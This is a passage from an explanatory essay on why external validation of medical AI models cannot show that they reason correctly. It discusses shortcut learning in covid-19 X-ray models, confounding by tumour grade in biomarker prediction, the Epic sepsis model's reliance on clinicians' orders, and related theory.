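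The method also looks for causes, but good diagnostic evidence, such as an abnormal D-dimer or a lung shadow, is often an effect of the disease. A method that discarded these findings would be of little use for judging whether a diagnostic model reasons correctly.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse a related training method in a setting where the disease can cause the signs. Some features have the same relation to the disease in every hospital, while others have a relation that shifts between hospitals. The method is meant to find features that a model can use in the same way everywhere. In the linear case, it succeeds if there are more hospitals than shifting features. Otherwise, its solution relies partly on the shifting features. A model that uses only shifting features can even have a lower error on the training hospitals than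 the best model that uses only stable ones. If X-rays contain 30 shifting features, from exposure settings to the position of the patient's arms, data from 30 hospitals would not be enough, even with unlimited patients at each.

A non-linear model can provably be almost identical to the sound one at the training hospitals and still fail at a sufficiently different hospital. The proofs show that such misleading models exist, but not how often training produces them. Success at 30 hospitals can therefore still count as evidence that a model's mechanism is sound, but not as proof.

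The choice of hospitals matters more than the number, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 20 different cues could each explain a model's success, and that each has a 10% chance of failing at any given hospital. If researchers chose five hospitals at random, about 12 of the cues (20 × 0.9⁵) would work at all of them. It would take 29 hospitals to bring the expected number below one. But if researchers suspect that the model relies on the scanner, one test at hospital C will settle that question.

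### Richens and Everitt's theorem

A more recent theorem seems to give defenders of external validation much stronger support. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. An agent here is anything that makes decisions based on what it observes, including a diagnostic program. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities.

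The changes are called local interventions. Each one alters a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, for example by curing a disease in everyone who has it. They must include interventions on every variable in the environment, even those the agent can't observe, and every random mixture of these interventions. If the agent always makes the best possible decision, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects how good the result is, apart from some finely tuned exceptions. If its decisions are slightly worse, the reconstruction has errors roughly in proportion to the shortfall and may miss weak causal links.

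A simplified example shows how decisions can reveal this information. A doctor treats patients on a ward whenever their risk of a disease is above 10%. We tell her that a colleague has already cured a random share of those who had it, and ask whether she would still treat everyone on the ward without testing anyone. She says yes until the share reaches 75%, then no. She must have believed the original risk was 40%, because 40% × 0.25 = 10%. The proof similarly finds the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes, and uses them to calculate the probabilities in the causal model.

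Richens and Everitt apply the result to a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To judge risks well there without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. They conclude that a medical AI with the same ability would need similar knowledge.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that decides well without this information could also decide well with it, by ignoring it. But it also makes the theorem's agents very different from ordinary clinical models. A fixed model whose only input is an X-ray must give the same risk for the same image whether pneumonia affects 50% of patients or 10%, although the correct risks are 85% and 39%. The theorem also assumes that some change in the environment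 alters the best decision. A fixed model of this kind cannot respond to that change, so it cannot meet the theorem's condition of deciding optimally both before and after it, however well it does in validation.

A few hospitals chosen for convenience also cover far less than the required range of changes. They may have bought their scanners from the same company or follow the same guidelines, so some variables barely change. Other variables change together, and nobody controls which ones do. Richens and Everitt expect that good decisions under a smaller range of changes would still reveal some causal knowledge. This is plausible, but their theorem does not establish how much good decisions at a handful of hospitals would reveal.

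They also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine the result. This holds for a diagnosis that nobody acts on, but not for a prediction that leads to treatment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later extension to tasks where the decision does affect these variables. The extension removes one obstacle to applying the theorem to clinical models, but hospitals still have to provide the range of changes.

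### A sound model can fail too

A poor external result does not identify the mechanism either. Suppose a hospital D scans its sickest patients in bed, as A and B do, but has old equipment that misses faint shadows. The lung shadow is visible in 60% of its patients with pneumonia and 15% of those without. If half the patients have pneumonia, the sound model classifies 72.5% of all patients correctly, and the scanner model 90%. Someone who treated external validation as a test of reasoning would wrongly conclude that the scanner model reasons better.

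Bayes' rule applies to failures as well. At hospital C, a sound model had a 5% chance of failing and a shortcut model 95%, so a failure would lower the probability that the model is sound from 50% to 5%. If C also had poor equipment, and a sound model had a 70% chance of failing there, a failure would lower that probability only to 42% (0.70/(0.70 + 0.95)).

A change in the definition of the disease can have the same effect. If one hospital diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays and another uses laboratory tests, the second will diagnose it in patients whose lungs look normal on an X-ray. A model that reads X-rays perfectly will miss these patients. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) uses an imaginary sepsis model that stops working at a second hospital to make a similar point, that a statistical description of how the data differ can leave the cause of the difference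 unclear.

Researchers can sometimes test rival explanations for a drop in accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks that did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Many of the covid-19 images in one training set came from scientific publications, which probably favour patients with visible signs of the disease, while the outside hospitals had identified patients by laboratory tests. So the researchers relabelled the outside data to count patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of covid-19. The networks still did much worse, so the different definitions are unlikely to explain the drop. The researchers needed this separate experiment because the drop in accuracy would have looked the same under either explanation.

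## What evidence have medical image models been found to use?

Researchers have found that medical image models can use three kinds of cue. Some come from the equipment or procedure used to produce the image, such as a scanner's contrast. Some are facts about the patient that are not signs of the disease, such as sex. The rest are biological features that tend to occur with what the model is meant to predict, such as immune cells in a tumour.

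### Covid-19 X-rays from separate sources

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way as the developers of several published covid-19 models, who had taken X-rays of covid-19 patients from one source and all their other X-rays from another. Any difference between the sources, however trivial, therefore separated the two groups perfectly. The researchers built one dataset like this and a second, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts, from a single region of Spain. The table gives the number of X-rays they reported for each collection.

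| | X-rays with covid-19 | X-rays without covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 408, from scientific publications and websites | 112,120, from one US hospital |
| Dataset 2 | 1,596, from several hospitals around Valencia | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

Networks trained on dataset 1 did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on dataset 2. Networks trained on dataset 2 also did well on X-rays like those they were trained on and poorly on dataset 1, so taking X-rays from a single region had not solved the problem. The gap was no smaller for a simpler network or a logistic regression. The team had examined hundreds of models by the time the study appeared in a journal in 2021, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Changing a model's design had little effect on its performance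 compared with changing its data.

The researchers first looked for the cues using saliency maps, an imperfect method that highlights the parts of an image that most affect the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the corners of the image, the outline of the heart, and the markers that label the left or right side of the body.

The researchers then edited X-rays and measured how the predictions changed. In one pair of X-rays, one from a patient with covid-19 and one from a patient without it, they swapped the side markers. The predicted odds of covid-19 rose about a millionfold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the odds for the patient without covid-19 by more than the marker swap did,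 and none lowered the odds for the patient with it by as much.

Shoulders had a similar effect. They tended to appear at the top edge of the X-rays with covid-19 and slightly lower in the others. When the researchers moved the shoulders in an X-ray without covid-19 to the top corners, the predicted odds of the disease rose about 700-fold. These numbers come from individual images, so they show that the networks can respond strongly to irrelevant details, but not how much of the networks' overall accuracy depended on those details.

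The networks may also have used real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate image-generating network to make X-rays without covid-19 look like X-rays with it, and the reverse. This network changed the markers and image borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, much as a radiologist would expect. The covid-19 networks' diagnoses usually changed to match the altered images.

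### Shortcuts that still work at the next hospital

A fall in accuracy reveals only the shortcuts that stop working, so DeGrave and colleagues checked whether other shortcuts might work in both datasets. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray's projection (whether the beam passed through the chest from front to back or back to front). The networks still did both tasks well on the other dataset. The difference in how patients were positioned was also similar in the two datasets.

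An invented example shows how much such cues could contribute. Suppose that, at two hospitals, 60% of patients with covid-19 and 40% of other patients are men, and that, independently of sex, 70% of patients with covid-19 and 30% of the others have a front-to-back X-ray. A model that only recognises men would have an AUROC of 0.60 at both hospitals. A model that combines the two cues would have an AUROC of 0.74 at both, without using anything in the lungs.

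DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of covid-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. Half of that performance disappeared in the other dataset, and shortcuts could explain part of the rest. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the rest came from shortcuts. The evidence is strongest for positioning, because the shoulder experiment shows that a network responded to it. As for sex, they showed only that a network can recognise it, which would help to diagnose covid-19 only if the proportion of men differed between patients with and without the disease. Some of the lost performance may also have come from real signs that look different on other hospitals' equipment.

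Developers can remove many shortcuts by collecting both groups of patients from the same hospitals over the same period. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, compared a network trained on such data from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group, with one trained on COVIDx, a popular public dataset. The table shows their AUROCs.

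| Training data | New images from the same source | Wisconsin | Spain | US archive from many institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Contrast and sharpness may explain much of the perfect score. Zhang and colleagues took 46,894 normal X-rays, altered the contrast or sharpness of half of them, and trained networks to detect the alteration. Although these networks had not been trained on covid-19, they separated COVIDx patients with the disease from those without it, with an AUROC of 0.81 using contrast and 0.84 using sharpness. In the three outside collections, their AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance.

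A sound model would produce steady results like the Henry Ford network's, but the hypothetical model that uses only sex and projection would be just as steady, with an AUROC only slightly lower. Collecting all the X-rays in one place removes differences between sources, but not differences between the kinds of people who do and don't have the disease.

### Recognising the hospital

Researchers knew before the pandemic that a network could use the hospital an X-ray came from as evidence. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC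 of 0.931 on new X-rays from both combined. Its AUROC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone.

The combined score was higher because the AUROC compares sick patients with healthy ones, including patients from different hospitals. If pneumonia was as common in the test set as in the whole collection, the sick patient was from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH in about 73% of these pairs. A model can rank all of that 73% correctly by recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, ignoring the images, the AUROC was 0.861. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two systems, much as networks can recognise hospitals from tissue slides.

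They then varied how common pneumonia was at each training hospital. When 5% of the sampled patients at both Mount Sinai and the NIH had pneumonia, the network had an AUROC of 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% had it at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its results are imprecise, but the experiment is good evidence that the networks used the hospital's identity when it helped predict pneumonia.

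External validation alone could have given the wrong impression. Training on the original mix of patients strongly rewarded recognising the hospital, yet the network trained this way had an AUROC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.756 for a network trained only at Mount Sinai and 0.725 for one trained only at the NIH. Anyone choosing among the three by these results would have picked the one trained on the mix. The differences may be due to chance, or the larger and more varied training set may also have helped the network learn more about lungs.

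Training a model at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the researchers noticed the visible differences between the images only when they looked through them afterwards.

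Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, chose a deliberately absurd task, predicting from knee X-rays whether people consumed refried beans or beer. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUROCs as 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, trying to remove cues such as the scanner's manufacturer and the clinic helped only slightly because the networks learned other patterns.

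Knees differ between men and women and change with age and weight, all of which may be related to drinking beer, so an AUROC of 0.73 doesn't prove that the network relied on equipment. The experiment shows that a network can perform moderately well when the image contains no direct evidence of the answer. Hill and colleagues caution that a network's ability to learn a cue does not show that it uses the cue in another task.

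### Tumour markers and tumour grade

Doctors choose some cancer treatments according to molecular markers, such as gene mutations. Laboratories normally test for these markers directly, but many researchers have trained networks to predict them from ordinary stained slides of the tumour, which are cheaper. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examined such networks using data from 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer.

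Tumour markers often occur together. For example, bowel tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive DNA caused by a faulty repair system, often also have a mutation in the BRAF gene. A network trained to find BRAF mutations can therefore do well by recognising how tumours with MSI look. It can also use the tumour's grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks, or signs of a high mutation burden, meaning a large total number of mutations.

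Dawood and colleagues tested for this by stratification, which means measuring performance separately within groups of patients who are alike in the suspected cue. If 80 of 100 high-grade tumours and 20 of 100 low-grade tumours have a mutation, a model that recognises only the grade has an AUROC of 0.80 overall, but 0.50 within each grade. Its overall AUROC would rise to 0.90 at a hospital where the numbers are 90 and 10, and fall to 0.60 at one where they are 60 and 40, although it can't detect the mutation itself at either.

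The real networks lay between this model and one that ignores grade. The table shows AUROCs for two models that predict mutations in the TP53 gene in endometrial cancer. The AUROCs come from replies to reviewers that Nature Biomedical Engineering published with the paper. The researchers trained the models on The Cancer Genome Atlas and tested them externally on another collection, CPTAC.

| Model | Atlas, all tumours | Atlas, high-grade only | CPTAC, all tumours | CPTAC, high-grade only |
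|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts TP53 alone | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts several markers at once | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Grade seems to explain part of the models' success in the Atlas, but the AUROC of 0.77 among high-grade tumours suggests that a good deal of it has other causes. Even the most accurate model possible would use grade if it helped, and would rank patients less accurately within a grade than across grades, so a lower AUROC within a grade doesn't mean that a model is badly built.

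Another of the TP53 models performed worse than chance on external data. Its AUROC among high-grade tumours was 0.70 in the Atlas but 0.36 in CPTAC. The researchers attribute this to a weaker link between high grade and TP53 mutations in CPTAC. A weaker link can explain a poor result across all tumours, but it doesn't so easily explain a reversed ranking among tumours that are all high-grade. The cause might be finer differences in appearance within that grade or some other difference between the collections.

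### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to the kinds of network that Dawood and colleagues had chosen, since other teams had reported robust results. The researchers added models based on TITAN, a large network that its developers had trained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports. Some of these models predicted one marker and others predicted several together. Performance still fell within subgroups, so the problem is unlikely to come from one network design. The results in the table come from these added models.

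Another reviewer suspected that differences between populations, rather than biology, explained the results. Dawood and colleagues replied that breast cancer patients with and without the markers differed little in age and sex, but substantially in grade. They also repeated the analysis in 717 White patients. The AUROC for predicting oestrogen receptor status, which helps doctors decide on hormone treatment, was 0.85 overall and 0.66 in tumours of the lowest grade. This is a good answer about demographics, but it doesn't rule out an explanation based on how hospitals prepare slides, which Howard and colleagues found to differ greatly in the same Atlas.

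The same reviewer asked whether the models had too few patients for each combination of markers. This is a plausible concern about one of the added experiments, in which the researchers trained a separate model for each grade. The AUROC for TP53 in breast cancer fell from 0.84 to about 0.73, but each of those models also had fewer patients to learn from. The objection is weaker when researchers test a single trained model in different subgroups, because the model has learned from the same patients in every comparison. Dawood and colleagues accept that separating the markers is hard, and argue that collecting enough tumours with every combination would be impractical.

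A more practical question was why a doctor would accept a prediction that is right 90% of the time when a direct test is available. The researchers agreed that the networks should not replace molecular tests. They suggested using the networks to decide which patients to test first, or in research where too little tissue remains for more tests.

The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* reports that, for some markers, the networks had accuracy scores of just over 80%, compared with around 75% for predictions from grade alone. Pathologists already record the grade, so the networks' useful contribution is about five points, and developers who report only the 80% make their models look much more informative than they are.

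### Immune cells in stomach cancer

A feature biologically linked to a disease can also be good evidence of it. *Deep learning-based radiomics and pathomics for decoding tumor microenvironment* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network by Hinata and colleagues for detecting stomach tumours with either MSI or the Epstein–Barr virus. It had an AUROC of 0.947 in an internal test and 0.870 in patients from elsewhere. Heat maps of the slides highlighted places where lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, had moved among the cells of the tumour's lining. Tumours of both types often contain many lymphocytes, so the network seems to have detected a feature they share.

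A heat map shows where a network responds, but *Mask of Truth*, a study of networks that analyse X-rays and eye photographs, points out that a network can focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature. Other evidence does make lymphocytes a believable explanation. Shen and colleagues cite a separate study that counted inflammatory cells and found a higher proportion of them in stomach tumours with MSI or the virus. Jang, Yim and Lee (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, describe another MSI model for bowel and stomach cancer whose heat maps also highlighted areas rich in immune cells.

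A model that uses real biological features can still perform unevenly across groups of patients. Networks that detect microsatellite instability (MSI) and Epstein-Barr virus in stomach cancer were tested on patients from several countries, and their AUROC ranged from 0.723 to 0.863 for MSI and from 0.672 to 0.859 for the virus. A feature can also mean different things in different types of tumour. In *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, networks mostly learned associations that pathologists already knew, but they usually classified tissue from mucus-producing tumours as lacking hormone receptors, which most such tumours have. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few of these tumours, and that the staining used to establish the correct answer may also have varied.

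### When is it fair to say "wrong reason"?

The side markers in the covid-19 X-rays are the wrong evidence to use. They were correlated with covid-19 only because researchers had combined images from different sources, so they would not help a doctor diagnose a new patient in a hospital.

Mount Sinai's scanners are a less clear case, because patients on the wards had pneumonia more often than those in the emergency department. A model that recognised the scanner could rank Mount Sinai's patients better for as long as each department kept its equipment. But "wrong reason" is still fair if doctors believe that the model's predictions are based on the lungs. They already know which department the patient is in, and they would have no reason to expect a new scanner to change the predictions.

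Whether a model should use facts about the patient, such as sex, depends on what the prediction is for. The thrombosis formula openly uses male sex as a predictor, and nobody considers this a fault. A network meant to estimate a patient's overall risk may reasonably use sex too, as long as the relation between sex and the disease holds where doctors will use the network. But if the network is meant to report what the X-ray shows, a hidden use of sex can mislead doctors. Suppose men have twice the odds of a disease that women have, and a network's estimate of 50% for a man already includes this difference. A doctor who thinks the estimate reflects only the man's lungs may double the odds again and arrive at 67%.

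Not every use of linked biology is a shortcut. Kim Branson, one of Dawood's co-authors, compares predicting BRAF mutations from features such as MSI to predicting rain from umbrellas. That comparison fits markers that merely tend to occur together. But lymphocytes in a tumour with MSI are probably a result of the condition the model is meant to detect, as an abnormal D-dimer is a result of a clot.

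Even a genuine sign of disease is poor evidence if it doesn't help distinguish between the conditions a doctor is considering. *RoentMod* describes a program that adds signs of one disease to normal chest X-rays. When researchers gave the altered images to existing diagnostic models, the predicted probabilities of other diseases also rose. This could be reasonable where diseases often occur together, but it is a problem if a doctor needs to know which one the patient has.

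The same problem arises with bowel cancer. MSI is a reason to consider drugs that help the immune system attack the tumour, while doctors treat the most common BRAF mutation with drugs that block the mutated protein's effects. A hospital could still use a model that confuses MSI with a BRAF mutation to choose which tumours to test first, because the laboratory test would correct its mistakes. If the model replaced the test, a patient with MSI and no BRAF mutation could receive a drug for a mutation the tumour does not have.

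## Can a model succeed by reading what clinicians already suspect?

A hospital record describes the patient and also shows what the staff thought. Lactate, for example, builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, so a high result is a warning of severe sepsis. The order for the test also predicts sepsis before the result comes back, because doctors often order it when they are already worried. Such an order is a care-process signal, meaning information in a record that reflects what clinicians did or suspected.

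### Orders and results

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a clinician's decision to order a non-routine test from the result, which reflects the patient's body. Sometimes the decision is more informative, because a doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night usually has a reason. The paper cites a finding that patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at an unusual time were less likely to survive three years than patients with an abnormal count.

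*Predicting Adverse Outcomes for Febrile Patients in the Emergency Department* describes a model that uses the tests staff ordered, without any results or vital signs, to predict how feverish patients will fare. In *Preserving Informative Presence*, an early warning model that used five vital signs and age had an AUROC of 0.831. Adding only whether staff had ordered laboratory tests raised it to 0.849. The gain was small, so orders don't always add much to good measurements of the patient.

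Using an order in this way differs from data leakage, in which a model receives information that would not have existed at the time of the prediction. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of discharge codes, notes written later and results that the laboratory had not yet reported. A lactate order, however, is already in the record when the model runs, so a developer who checks every timestamp will find nothing wrong. The model may still be useless to a doctor who hasn't yet thought of sepsis.

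Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, and that staff order a lactate test for 80 of them and for 90 of the other 900. A model that gives a high risk to everyone with an order and a low risk to everyone else has an AUROC of 0.85, the average of its sensitivity (0.80) and specificity (0.90). It will score the same at any other hospital where staff order the test for the same shares of both groups, so an external validation there will look excellent. But before anyone orders the test, the model gives all 1,000 patients the same risk, and its AUROC is 0.5.

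A federal quality measure encourages early treatment of sepsis, which gives American hospitals a particular reason to handle it alike. Clinicians' habits still differ, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that developers have to retrain models for new hospitals because these habits vary more from place to place than the diseases themselves.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a regression formula that repeatedly uses the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. One of its inputs is whether the patient has received antibiotics, which doctors give when they suspect an infection.

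Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, this was a confidence interval from three sites, and Epic gave no single estimate. A University of Michigan team tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63. The review pooled three outside studies, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and found an AUROC of 0.65.

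Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

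External validation in Michigan showed that the model ranked patients poorly, with an AUC of 0.63, but it did not show how much of that performance came from clinicians' suspicions. The test did suggest that the model added little to what doctors already knew. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 (7%) whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 hospitalisations at the same centre. They looked for the first order that suggested a plan to treat sepsis (antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test). In 84.8% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for the disease. Predictions made before patients met the criteria therefore often came after a doctor had begun to act.

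*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a similar gap. In a survey, 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used definition of sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues calculated the model's performance three times, including fewer of its predictions each time. They counted a score of six or more as an alert.

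| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital looks very good in the first row and useless in the last. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic replied that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence that the model benefits patients.

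The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 can't all be attributed to copying doctors, because predictions made earlier in a stay also have less information to draw on. When the first of these orders appeared, patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders for tests and drugs on record, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If earlier and sparser data caused that fall of 0.09, the same effect would account for more than half of the Epic model's fall of 0.15.

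The scoring method may also have contributed. The researchers used the highest score from the period they examined in each stay. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours and so could have had many more chances of a high score. This could push the AUROC below 0.5 even if the model had some ability to recognise early sepsis.

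None of these explanations makes the model useful as an early warning. It flagged only one in five sepsis cases before staff acted, and 95% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

### The updated model

Epic's second version, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They calculated the AUROC first from predictions made before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, then from predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or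 a culture, if that order came earlier. For the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, the last column shows how long before this earlier cut-off the alert typically came.

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians acted | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
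| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

A drop of 0.01 to 0.03 is far smaller than the original model's drop in the earlier study. The two studies are hard to compare because they defined sepsis differently, but Wong and colleagues also ran the original version on the same patients. It did worse than the new one both before patients met the sepsis criteria and before clinicians acted. Sepsis models evidently do not have to rely on clinicians' suspicion.

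The result is still less reassuring than it looks in the table. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as infected only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so every case in the study is one that clinicians eventually suspected. The study can't show whether the model would find patients they miss altogether. The model was also live, so an alert could prompt the cultures and antibiotics that define a case. Wong and colleagues think this had little effect, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

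Measured performance also depends on which scores are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the updated model had an AUROC of 0.86 when each patient counted once, by their highest score, but 0.62 when every prediction counted. The second measure is closer to the situation of a doctor who looks at the current score during a ward round. In the four health systems, at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

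The result can also depend on which order researchers treat as the first sign of suspicion. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that another model lost no accuracy for Sepsis-3 when the test stopped at the orders for cultures and intravenous antibiotics, but its AUROC fell to 0.75 when the test stopped at the first lactate order.

The original model remains relevant. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

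### Predicting outcomes from the bill

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could do with little more than clinicians' actions. They used data from 42,896,026 hospitalisations at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Their neural network received basic facts about each patient and the admission, plus everything the hospital charged for on the first day, such as a chest X-ray, two troponin tests (which detect heart damage) and an aspirin. It received no test results, vital signs or clinical notes.

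They compared it with published models that had used full electronic records.

| Outcome | AUROC from charges | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The researchers conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", and that a model should beat these figures before anyone claims it can guide doctors' decisions about individual patients. This benchmark is sensible because a list of charges can predict death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, which makes a model's score of 0.85 less impressive.

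The study is weaker evidence about what the full-record models use. For deaths, the charges model ranks 11% of patient pairs in the wrong order and the full-record models 5%, so the extra information more than halves the errors. The comparison is rough, because the full-record models came from two hospitals and different patients. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also report that simple facts known at admission, such as age and whether the patient arrived as an emergency, captured most of the predictive information on their own, so much of the charges model's success did not come from charges.

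Another of their experiments shows that the meaning of an action depends on its context. A network trained on all patients predicted heart attack patients' outcomes less well than one trained only on heart attack patients. A clinician may order a troponin test for one patient because of a serious worry and for another as a matter of routine.

A model that responds to the order can also be wrong once the test result is known. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and it comes back normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but the model still reports a high risk because the test was ordered. If the doctor then orders more tests to find out why the reported risk is high, those orders may raise it further.

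### Asthma and pneumonia

Clinicians' judgement can also enter a model through the treatments they choose. The pneumonia model predicted a low risk for patients with asthma because they had received intensive care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the history of that project, which began in the mid-1990s. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

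A less accurate system that produced readable rules revealed the asthma pattern. The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned it too. They could have corrected for asthma, but they didn't know what else the networks might have learned, so they used logistic regression instead.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate but still readable model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUROC was 0.857. It too predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. Predicted risk was also lower for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors had not ordered the test for patients who looked healthy.

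Testing the model on similar patients could not have revealed the danger. Suppose 6% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, but 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 6% is perfectly calibrated for these patients at every hospital that sends them to intensive care. If its developers raised the prediction to 20% to protect these patients, its calibration would get worse at all of those hospitals. The 6% prediction becomes wrong only when a hospital acts on it and sends the patients home.

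The original prediction is right for some purposes. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want to know that patients with asthma usually survive pneumonia. The insurer is predicting what will happen under existing care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

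### Two questions before deployment

Yang and colleagues propose that developers answer two questions before a hospital uses a model. Does the information that the model's performance depends on exist when doctors most need help? And is there evidence that the model still performs well when those conditions change?

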